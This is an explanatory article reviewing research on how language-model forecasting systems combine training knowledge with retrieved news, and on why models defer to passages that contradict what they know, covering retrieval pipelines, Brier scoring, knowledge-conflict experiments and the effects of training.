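# Why language models defer to retrieved context on questions about future events

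## How a forecasting model uses memory and retrieved news

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, history and general knowledge, rather than by extrapolating a series of numbers. Prediction platforms post questions about future events for people to answer, and in recent years researchers have put the same questions to language models, which have become good at answering them. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench ranking, could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, though it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament in spring 2026 in which a team of professionals still finished ahead of a team of the best bots, but the margin was small enough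 to be chance.

The leading forecasting systems search the news before they answer, and what they find usually changes the forecast. Separating what the model learned in training from the news the system retrieves for each question helps explain why.

### Memory and context

Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up a language model, called weights or parameters, until the model is good at continuing text, and those numbers come to store many facts in the process. In an example from *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a model continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France", without a document to consult. Knowledge that a model can state this way is called parametric knowledge, and a specific answer it can recall to a specific question, such as "France", is called a stored answer.

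The context is the text a model receives for a single request, made up of the instructions, the question, and any documents that the surrounding software has added. It doesn't change the model's weights or carry over to the next request. The context can disagree with the answer stored in the weights, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Suppose a sentence before the question places Paris in Italy. If the model then answers "Italy", it is deferring, meaning that it gives the answer the context supports instead of the one it would have given without it.

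Parametric knowledge also ends at a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or no information. Developers train a model on text gathered up to a certain month and seldom update it afterward, partly because new material can damage what it has already learned (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025, *LLMLagBench*). *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on the forecasting system of the investment firm Bridgewater, uses OpenAI's o3 as an example. OpenAI gives 31 May 2024 as its cutoff, so later news can reach that model only through outside tools.

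A model's declared training cutoff only roughly marks where its knowledge ends. Anthropic declared a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but Pęzik and colleagues found its knowledge of news events thinning from early 2023 onwards. Such lags may arise because most existing text still describes the old situation for a good while after a change, a point made in *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 redrawing of its administrative map. A model may also know about events after its official cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was a month later than the official one, and it then gave the correct day for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. They could not tell whether the model had seen the date in training or guessed it, since newspapers were already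 discussing a possible visit in October.

Forecasting systems usually make up for a model's training cutoff with retrieval. They search an archive or the web and put the passages they find into the context. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), an early benchmark, already made the argument for this. Its models had trained on text from before 2020 and its questions concerned later events, so the models could only get information about those events through retrieval.

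### One forecast from question to number

Suppose someone asks a forecasting system in April whether the merger of companies A and B will close by 30 June. The system's model has a knowledge cutoff in the previous autumn.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses questions from forecasting platforms, where each question has a headline, a paragraph of background, a resolution criterion that defines what counts as Yes, and dates for opening, closing and resolving. For the merger question, the background might explain that the two companies have agreed to merge and that a regulator is reviewing the deal. The criterion might require the companies to announce completion before midnight on 30 June. The regulator's approval would then make Yes more likely but would not be enough to meet the criterion.

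Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as

$$\hat{\pi} = \hat{P}(Z = 1 \mid \mathcal{I}_t), \qquad t < \tau$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, $\tau$ is the date the question resolves, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is all the information available before $t$, the moment of the forecast. The forecast $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability of a Yes given that information. For the merger, $\mathcal{I}_t$ includes what the model learned up to the autumn and what the archive holds in April, but it cannot include the outcome.

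Many systems turn archived news into a numerical forecast in much the same way. Halawi and colleagues built an influential version, and in *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) rebuilt it around small open models in an easy-to-follow form.

The model first writes its own search queries. The prompt supplies the question, its background and the dates, and tells the model to break the question into sub-questions before writing short queries. The sub-questions widen the search. In an election example from Halawi and colleagues, a direct query returns polls, while sub-questions lead to campaign finance and the economy. For the merger, the model might write one query with the names of the two companies and the regulator, and another about trouble with the financing.

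Lu and Zhang's system then searches only articles from the sixty days before the forecast. It converts each query and article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the twenty articles whose lists are closest to those of the queries. In the merger case, these include some old background pieces, some market commentary, and one article reporting that the regulator cleared the deal last week.

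The model then rates each article's relevance from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), and the standard version of the system keeps up to ten articles rated 4 or higher. The clearance article would presumably get a 6. The model is instructed to rate how closely the content bears on the question, using only the information provided. The prompt includes no instruction to consider whether the article is true or who published it.

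The model then summarizes each remaining article in at most eight bullet points of specific detail. Because the prompt warns against vague statements, a line like "regulator cleared the deal last week" can reach the last stage without the hedges and attributions it had in the original.

The model then makes its forecast. The prompt tells it to act as an expert superforecaster and gives it the question, the criterion, today's date and the bullet points. The model must write at least three reasons why the answer might be No and at least three why it might be Yes, rate the strength of each, weigh them together, and finish with a number between 0 and 1. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the same prompt produces different reasoning, and often a different number, each time, so the system runs this stage five times and reports the median.

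Taking the median of the five runs limits the effect of one outlying run, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the bullet points, because all five runs use the same ones.

Halawi and colleagues combined six forecasts from two versions of GPT-4 using a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes. Metaculus's baseline bots also pool five forecasts per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the platform's analyses. Metaculus presents the news to its own bots as a research assistant's findings, then asks them to describe the status quo and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. In the merger example, the status quo is that the deal has not closed, so that instruction pushes the forecast away from what the article suggests.

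Other systems go further and let the model run its own search. In the system that Alur and colleagues describe, several copies of the model (agents) research the question independently, and each decides what to look up next based on what it has just read. A supervisor, another copy of the model, looks for disagreements in their reasoning and can search again to settle them. A final correction moves the probability away from 0.5, because language models tend to hedge. The simplest design in *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) searches once, reads five passages and forecasts once. The number of passages that share the context with the clearance article therefore varies a good deal between systems.

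In all of these designs, the model's parametric knowledge shapes the queries, the relevance ratings and the reasons for and against. Halawi and colleagues explicitly prompt the model to draw arguments from both the retrieved information and what it learned in training, and to consider base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened in the past. Without the news, the last stage still returns a number, which is the prior estimate. The difference between that estimate and the forecast made with the articles shows how far the news moved the model.

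### Resolution and the Brier score

A question resolves when someone applies its criterion to what happened and records a Yes or a No. Forecasters can then measure how close they came, usually with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. If a forecaster says 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 on three questions and only the first resolves Yes, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average about 0.16. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

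The 0.25 baseline is weak. Only 15% of the questions Lu and Zhang used resolved Yes, so a forecaster who knew only that rate and always answered 0.15 would get a better score, about 0.13.

The score rewards honesty in a precise sense. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster reports $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster can't control the last term, and the other is smallest when $f = p$. The value of $(f-p)^2$ is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low by a given amount. A system that doesn't change its forecast when real news has raised the probability by some amount therefore loses as much as one that raises its forecast by that amount when nothing has happened. So deference on the merger question is not a fault in itself. If the regulator did clear the deal, the forecast should go up, and retrieval is meant to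 supply such news.

Waiting for questions to resolve can take months, so most researchers backtest. They take questions that have already resolved, limit the news archive to articles from before an earlier date, and ask the model to forecast as of that date. This works only if the model has no stored answer to the question, which is why imprecise training cutoffs worry researchers such as Paleka and colleagues. Before each of their test periods, Zhang and Stadie checked for stored answers by asking five models, without retrieval, about 20 dated events of 2026. Every model answered "unknown" to all of them.

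### The explanation in two steps

Those answers of "unknown" are the starting point for a common two-step explanation of why forecasting models defer to the news so readily.

1. Models follow the context more when their own knowledge is weak.
2. A future event leaves them no stored answer, so nothing holds them back.

On this account, the merger question is the extreme case of weak knowledge. When a model is asked for the capital of France, it can compare a wrong passage with what it learned in training. It has no such knowledge about 30 June, so it should take the clearance article more or less at face value, whether the article is real or invented. Zhang and Stadie come close to this last point when they write that a model cannot check an event after its cutoff, and so cannot tell real news from invented news.

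The steps are separate claims, and each can fail on its own.

Weak knowledge may have less to do with deference than the account supposes. Models also follow passages that contradict facts they can state correctly, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) argues that when a model has only one passage, the passage's quality is a better predictor of whether the model follows it than the model's own certainty. Even if deference does rise as knowledge weakens, the missing stored answer can explain only the rise. If models already defer most of the time on things they know, the missing answer would explain little, and the reasons for deference in forecasting would mostly be the same as the reasons for deference anywhere.

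Weak knowledge might be a major reason a model defers to retrieved news, but the model may still have grounds for resisting it. Even if a model cannot recall whether companies A and B completed their merger by 30 June, it can estimate the probability before reading any article, from how often announced mergers go through and how long regulators tend to take. A news report might then move that estimate only part of the way toward the reported outcome. A reader can also have reasons to doubt a report without being able to check it. An analyst with no contact at the regulator could still find clearance in April suspiciously early, and could notice that only one outlet had the story.

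## When models follow a passage that contradicts what they know

The first step of the explanation can be tested on questions with settled answers. If models defer because they lack the knowledge to reject a passage, a model that has learned the answer should keep it when a passage contradicts it. Researchers have tested this since 2021, usually by asking a model a question without documents, recording its answer, then asking again with a passage that contradicts that answer.

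### Swapped names and fluent passages

In the first large test, models often ignored the passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions with a matching passage and replaced the answer wherever it appeared. A passage in which the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 became one in which it declared war on Taiwan. They kept only the questions that a model had got right with the original passage, and counted how often it now gave the original answer ($p_o$), the substitute ($p_s$) or something else. Their memorization ratio compares the first two:

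$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that returns the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times has a ratio of 20/70, or 29%.

The models were mostly versions of T5, an older Google model, which the team had trained further to answer questions from retrieved passages. After training on Natural Questions, a standard question set, T5 went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news stories, it did so up to 75% of the time. On questions like those in training, this rate rose from under 15% to 50% or more as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* summarizes these results by saying that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, which doesn't show how much the rate depended on the model and its training.

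These results partly fit the weak-knowledge account. A model trained on Natural Questions had a ratio of about 30% on questions from its training set, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had never come up in training.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the models' stubbornness came partly from how names were swapped in the passages. A mechanical swap changes only the name, so the rest of the passage still points to the old answer. For example, a model may read that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument.

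Researchers asked each of eight models a question and had it explain the background to its answer. They then changed the answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new one. For example, a model that named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind would receive a coherent paragraph about Jeff Dean holding the post. To remove answers that a model held only loosely, they dropped any question on which it changed its mind after rereading its own background. The model then chose between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain".

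The models mostly kept their stored answers when given passages with swapped names, as T5 had, but gave them up when given fluent passages. On PopQA, a set of about 14,000 simple questions built from the Wikidata database, ChatGPT kept its stored answer in only 3.7% of the cases where it picked a side and all the evidence was against that answer. GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of such cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 15.8%. ChatGPT's result matches the 96% deference that *Three Regimes* quotes for this study.

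Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models, so what the models knew can't explain the difference. They also read 50 cases in which a model kept its stored answer despite a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override or a passage that didn't directly contradict that answer.

Models often returned to their own answer when a passage supported it. Given one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time, and about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects. With one supporting passage and two contradicting ones, it kept its answer half the time. ChatGPT kept its answer 43% and 30% of the time in these two conditions. Passage order strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

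In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) paid people to read up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 unambiguous factual questions. For about a quarter of the questions, the results supported more than one answer. A model that searches will therefore sometimes see passages that support different answers, and not just a single passage that contradicts what it knows. It is least likely to keep its stored answer when it sees only the contradicting passage.

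### How wrong the passage is, and how sure the model is

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how a model's tendency to follow a passage depends on how wrong the passage is and how confident the model is in its own answer. Wu, Wu and Zou collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a text containing the answer, and then changed the answers by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and altered names to three degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

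They define two ways a model can go wrong. Here $r(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ with no passage, and $r(q \mid c)$ is its answer after reading passage $c$.

$$\text{Context bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c)\text{ wrong} \mid c \text{ wrong},\ r(q)\text{ right}\,]$$

$$\text{Prior bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c)\text{ wrong} \mid c \text{ right},\ r(q)\text{ wrong}\,]$$

Context bias is how often a model replaces its own correct answer with a wrong one from the passage, and prior bias is how often it keeps its own wrong answer when the passage gives the correct one. A model that always copied the passage's answer would have a context bias of 100% and a prior bias of zero.

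GPT-4o leaned a long way towards copying. When its own answer was right and the passage wrong, it took the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus was the most resistant of the six models, taking the wrong answer 31.3% of the time, and GPT-3.5 the least, at 62.6%. In the opposite case, with a correct passage and a wrong answer of its own, GPT-4o accepted the correction 90.3% of the time. (The summary table in *ClashEval* puts GPT-4o's context bias at 30.4%, half of 60.8%. The same halving runs through all six models, so the table evidently expresses these errors as a share of all conflicts, with both kinds weighted equally. The definition calls for the larger number.)

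The models followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence in the three models for which token probabilities were available, a token being a word or piece of a word. They averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the answer each model gave without a passage, plotted that average against the rate at which the model preferred the passage, and fitted a straight line for each subject area. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45, so going from no confidence to complete certainty would lower the rate by 10 to 45 percentage points, depending on the subject. Confidence mattered a good deal for questions about dates and relatively little for questions about news, which were drawn from March 2024 headlines and which the models couldn't properly answer without the passage.

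The further a false value lies from a model's own answer, the less often the model adopts it. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and the model's own answer was 20 mg. It accepted 45 mg from a falsified page, but went back to 20 mg when the page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It did not know the correct dose, but it had a rough idea of a normal one. The same trend held across the question set. Longpre and colleagues had seen something similar when they replaced numbers and dates with words. On familiar questions, T5 returned the original answer at least 83% of the time.

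Models' probabilities also contain information that could help them resist wrong passages, but ordinary answering makes poor use of it. Wu and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answer with the passage and without it, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. After they put the two measures on a common scale, GPT-4o's accuracy on conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It gave up about a third as many correct answers as before, but rejected more correct passages (8.5% of conflicts, up from 2.1%).

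*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used a different measure of uncertainty and found almost no correlation (0.003) between it and how far a passage shifted a model's answers. The study sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the spread across groups as the model's uncertainty. The models were small, at 7 billion parameters each, and answered at most 13% of the questions correctly without a passage. With so little firm knowledge in the sample, the test was unlikely to detect any protection that knowledge gives against a contradictory passage.

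### One sentence against a known fact

Much of this evidence comes from older models. The most direct test on recent ones is *Three Regimes*, in which the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata put 9,970 queries to five models. Three are commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and two have downloadable weights (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick).

Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, such as who directed a given film, and sorted them into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Views ranged from 27 to almost half a million a month, and they stand in for how often the fact appeared in a model's training data. The study paired each question with a false answer of the same kind, stated flatly in one sentence with no source, such as "The director of [film] is [wrong person]." Each model answered the question on its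 own, then again with the false sentence before it.

Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. The subject's popularity hardly mattered for these models. Claude, for example, followed the sentence on all 150 of the least-viewed subjects and on 98.7% of the most-viewed.

These totals include facts that the models didn't know. Without the misleading sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, although the scoring looked for matching text and may have missed some correct answers with short surnames. With the misleading sentence, Claude gave the false answer on all but about 4 of the 450 questions. Even if all four were among the 234 it had answered correctly, it switched from a correct answer to the false one on the other 230, or 98%. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives at least 272 of 279, or 97%.

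Llama was the exception, following the false sentence on 94.7% of the obscure subjects and 72.0% of the popular ones. Most of the sentences it did not follow contradicted facts it knew, though some were absurd enough to be recognized as false even without knowing the correct answer, including one in which an Assyrian king of about 1800 BC was the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

The resistance is greater, but still weak, across a wider range of models. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school arithmetic, adding a claim about the answer attributed to either the user or a document. Models that had the right answer kept it against a wrong claim 41% of the time when the claim came from the user, and 31% when it came from a document.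 When the model was wrong and the claim was right, it adopted the correction nearly nine times in ten. Claims from documents influenced the models more than claims from users in 39 of the 54 pairings of model and question set.

Several of the 27 models are tiny by current standards, and Xie and colleagues found common sense the hardest kind of knowledge to override, so the averages don't transfer directly to a system like GPT-5.5. Still, on average, the models abandoned an answer they knew for a bare assertion more than half the time. Li and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to keep its correct answers 67% of the time, up from 18%, but it then accepted only 65% of valid corrections, down from 92%.

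### Committing to an answer first

In *Three Regimes*, popularity began to matter once a model had already given its own answer. In this version, the model's answer to the question alone stays in the conversation, and the user then writes "New source disagrees", adds the false sentence and repeats the question. The figures below are the percentage of questions on which each model gave the false answer.

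| Model | False sentence alone | After its own earlier answer | Least popular third | Most popular third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

The last two columns break down the results after an earlier answer. To measure the effect of popularity, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model. In simplified form,

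$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log(v+1)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model follows the false sentence and $v$ is the number of monthly page views. The coefficient $\beta$ was negative for all five models, between −0.38 and −0.50. For Claude it was −0.39. Suppose Claude follows a false sentence 95% of the time when the subject gets 100 views a month. With 10,000 views the odds of following shrink to about a sixth of what they were, and the rate falls to roughly 76%. Gemini has the largest coefficient, but it barely moved between the bottom and top thirds, and its effect loses statistical significance when hedged answers count as a separate outcome.

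A model that has committed itself does resist more on facts it probably knows well. In another version, the model saw a single message that stated its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. Claude still followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a commercial model needs its own words in the conversation before it treats the matter as a conflict. But only the longer version included a statement that a new source disagreed. Either that statement or the model's own words could have caused the resistance, and the experiment can't separate them.

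The shorter version offers the clearest comparison between having a correct stored answer and lacking one. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.3% of the questions it had got wrong and 98.2% of those it had got right. For Claude, the rates were 95.4% and 93.2%. Only Llama showed a large gap, following the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right.

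Marjanović and colleagues found that models were also less likely to adopt a passage's answer for facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, even though these facts appear in several versions in the training data. Llama 2 adopted the answer in an altered or updated passage on 78% of the questions about fixed facts and 61% of those about changing ones. The other two models they tested showed gaps of 17 to 19 points in the same direction. The number of times people had edited a fact on Wikidata predicted resistance better than popularity did, with a correlation of −0.27.

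This fits poorly with the weak-knowledge account, because a model's knowledge of changing facts ought to be weaker, and news is largely about things that change. The effect is also modest. Edits, popularity and uncertainty together explained only about 14% of the variation, and Marjanović and colleagues expected the effect to be smaller in larger models. When Jeripity Venkata counted Wikidata edits for the 450 PopQA subjects, the count had no predictive value once popularity was accounted for. However, PopQA consists mostly of fixed facts about creative works, so the two results may describe different kinds of question. The count also covered every edit to the subject's entry, not just edits to the fact being asked about.

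### What the task calls for

In *Three Regimes*, changing the instructions affected the models' answers more than anything else tested. On 100 of the questions, each model received the same false sentence under two different prompts. When told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. The other prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to "use your own knowledge, not the document". With this warning, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. The models were again less likely to give false answers about popular facts. Claude's rate fell from 12% on the least popular third to zero on the most popular, and Llama's from 56% to 27%.

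The three commercial models still had their stored answers after reading the false sentence. Gemini followed the sentence 96% of the time even after committing to another answer, but only 12% of the time when told to answer from its own knowledge. Most of its earlier deference must therefore have come from treating the sentence as material to use in the task, not from lacking an answer of its own.

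The wording of a prompt can change how often a model follows a passage. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4 followed passages less often when the prompt let it use reasonable judgment than when the prompt demanded strict adherence to the text, and its confidence in its own answer had more influence on whether it did. When Li and colleagues told a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering to rely only on its own knowledge, it kept its correct answers 57% of the time, up from 45%.

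Instructions don't always work this well, even on strong models. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it consistently under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. They then wrote plausible and implausible passages that contradicted these beliefs. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, the plausible passage attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

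That is far from GPT-5.5's 6% in *Three Regimes*, even though the models are closely related. The materials probably explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues used questions with more than one defensible answer and full passages, with real sources behind the plausible ones, whereas the trivia test used a single unsupported sentence to contradict a fact about a film. The instructions also differed, but when Sun and colleagues varied how strongly theirs were worded, the scores changed and the order of the three conditions did not. Stored beliefs also interfered with following the passage. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with its beliefs.

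### How much is left for weak knowledge to explain

Weak knowledge explains almost none of the deference to a single contradicting sentence, at least for the best models in the trivia test. If GPT-5.5 abandons correct answers at least 97% of the time, then having no stored answer can raise its deference by at most three points. Weak knowledge explains more in older or smaller models. In *ClashEval*, deference varied by up to 45 points with the model's confidence, and Llama's deference varied by 23 points with popularity even when the false sentence appeared alone.

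A model is also more likely to keep its stored answer when something in the conversation prompts it to use that answer, whether an earlier reply, a second passage that supports the answer or an instruction to rely on memory. Under those conditions the model keeps well-known facts more often than obscure ones, and the first step of the explanation holds. The basic forecasting pipeline provides few such prompts. Halawi and colleagues do tell the model to use what it learned in training, but the model doesn't write down its own prior estimate before it reads the articles, and the retrieved news may all support the same answer.

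The near-total figures come from one researcher's experiment on simple trivia, mostly directors, screenwriters and genres, in which the passage was a sentence with no author, date or publication. Someone who types a flat statement above a question may well want the model to accept it, and a model that does would not necessarily accept a news report. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that results from invented conflicts don't reliably carry over to real retrieved documents.

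Even if these results are heavily discounted, the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss. Suppose the question about companies A and B concerned a merger that collapsed years ago, and the model could recall the collapse. If one well-written article in the context said the deal closed on schedule, and the prompt didn't ask the model to use its own knowledge, these experiments suggest that the model would quite often answer that the deal had closed.

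## What in training and in the network produces deference

A language model's preference for retrieved documents comes from training, not from a rule written by developers. Some stages of training strengthen the preference and others weaken it. Researchers have partly traced how trained models resolve conflicts between memory and retrieved text, mostly by disabling parts of small models and observing how the answers change.

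### Learning to copy

Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Suppose a news story names a company's new chief executive in its first paragraph and again in its fifth. Only a model that has already learned the name can predict it at the first mention, but at the second a model can copy it from the first. A model can learn to copy much sooner than it can learn to recall such names, because copying works for any name in any document, while recall requires learning a separate fact for each.

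In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university and degree subject. When each document described a person only once, the networks learned to recall these facts but never learned to use a passage about someone who was not in the training data. When each document held two differently worded paragraphs about the same person, the networks learned to copy facts from a passage first, and then to recall them from memory. These networks consistently followed passages that contradicted their memory, even on facts they could recall with high confidence.

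So when their training text had never contradicted itself, these networks followed the passage even if they had memorized a different answer. Kim and colleagues then added errors to the training text. With a probability of 1%, they replaced a fact in a document's opening paragraph with a random alternative and left the later paragraph correct, so that copying sometimes gave the wrong answer. The networks still preferred the passage early in training, but they switched to memory as their recall improved. The team's explanation is that if the earlier text is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, copying can be right at most $1-p$ of the time, so recall works better once its accuracy passes that level.

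The same arithmetic favors copying when the network never learned the fact. The birth cities came from a list of 200, so a blind guess is right about once in 200 tries, while copying is right nine times in ten even at the highest error rate the team used, 10%. This suggests that random errors in training text would teach a network to prefer its memory only for facts it has learned, though that inference goes a step beyond the experiment. The networks trained with errors did answer fewer questions about unfamiliar people correctly from a passage, only 31.5% in the 1% condition, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to disuse. Once the networks knew nearly everyone in their training data, they rarely needed to copy, and the skill faded.

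Natural text mentions a few people very often and most people rarely. When the team gave the invented people similarly uneven frequencies, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose to 84.0%. The networks now relied on memory for the people they had seen most often and on the passage for the rarest, even though they could sometimes have recalled the rare facts correctly. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) had earlier found a similar balance in classifiers. When all categories were about equally rare, the network learned only from context. When a few categories dominated, it memorized those and lost the ability to learn from context. With a moderate skew, it could do both.

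Training can therefore produce the first step of the common explanation, that models follow text more when their knowledge is weak, but it needs the right mixture of text. Uneven frequencies weren't enough in these experiments, because without the 1% of errors the networks mostly followed the passage at every level of confidence.

Kim and colleagues found a similar sequence in Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout pretraining. The models learned to copy from the passage before they learned to recall facts, and they shifted from favoring the passage to favoring memory. At the end of pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia gave its stored answer in 87% of conflicts between the two and the passage's answer in 5%.

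### What instruction tuning changes

GPT-5.5 and Claude did nearly the opposite, following a single false sentence almost every time. One difference is that commercial models are trained further after pretraining. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies. Many of the requests come with a document that the good reply draws on.

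Kim and colleagues compared Pythia with a version tuned on Tulu, a public set of instruction-following examples. When a passage contradicted the model's stored answer, the tuned version followed the passage 78% of the time, up from 5%, and kept its stored answer 18% of the time, down from 87%. Olmo-7B, another open model, went from following the passage 39% of the time to 72%.

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the documents by tuning copies of the same models on about 29,000 examples, either with or without the supporting passages. On a question set built around conflicts, the Llama 3.1 copy tuned with passages scored 72.3% and the copy tuned without them scored 60.7%. The copy tuned with passages gave them its highest attention weight for about 61% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 24% for the other copy, which attended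 mostly to its own earlier words. When the researchers removed the passages at test time, the models tuned with them did worse, apparently because they had come to rely less on parametric knowledge.

Some developers deliberately train models to defer to retrieved context. The tuning data in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for example, includes cases where the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right. The stated aim is to make the model rely on retrieved evidence over its memory. Developers do this to reduce invented answers, which is sensible for an assistant that reads a company's current price list.

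Reliance on the context can also fall as instruction tuning continues. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) measured this reliance repeatedly during tuning. Llama 2 7B started at about 30% on their tests, rose to 60%, and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They saw the same rise and fall in Pythia and Mistral models and with three different tuning datasets.

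Their explanation starts from two kinds of training example. In one, the passage mentions that someone called Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks what Emmy played. The model can't know this without the passage. In the other, the passage and question are about Einstein, whose violin the model already knows about. Goyal and colleagues call examples like Emmy's context-critical. They then analyze a network with a single layer, in which the score of a possible answer $a$ is, in simplified notation,

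$$\text{score}(a) = \sigma_c\,v_c(a) + \sigma_s\,v_s(a) + \sigma_r\,v_r(a)$$

In a question about the capital of Thailand with a passage that names Bangkok, the subscripts stand for the context ($c$, "Bangkok"), the subject ($s$, "Thailand") and the relation ($r$, "capital"). Each $v(a)$ is how strongly that word points to the answer $a$, and each $\sigma$ is the attention the network gives the word. At the start of tuning, the network makes its largest errors on examples like Emmy's, and correcting them raises $\sigma_c$. Once it handles those well, most of the remaining error comes from examples like Einstein's, where the name alone predicts the answer. Correcting these moves attention back to the subject and lowers $\sigma_c$.

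Experiments on Llama 2 support this account. Training only on the examples that came with a passage did not stop the decline, but also removing the quarter of those examples whose answers the model could most easily predict without the passage very nearly stopped it.

Other results are just as mixed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that general tuning can weaken a model's ability to extract information from the text a user supplies. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on simple conflicts between memorized facts and supplied text, such as a false capital city. Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, reduced how often Qwen3 models gave the memorized answer by an average of 13 percentage points. It raised that rate by 21 points in the Instruct version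 of Mistral's Ministral-3 and lowered it by 5 in the Reasoning version.

The effect of instruction tuning on deference depends on which examples the tuning contains. The makers of GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini don't publish their tuning examples, so the cause of the near-total deference in those models is partly a guess. In *Three Regimes*, Jeripity Venkata suspects that the same tuning makes these models follow the document by default and ignore it so well when told to.

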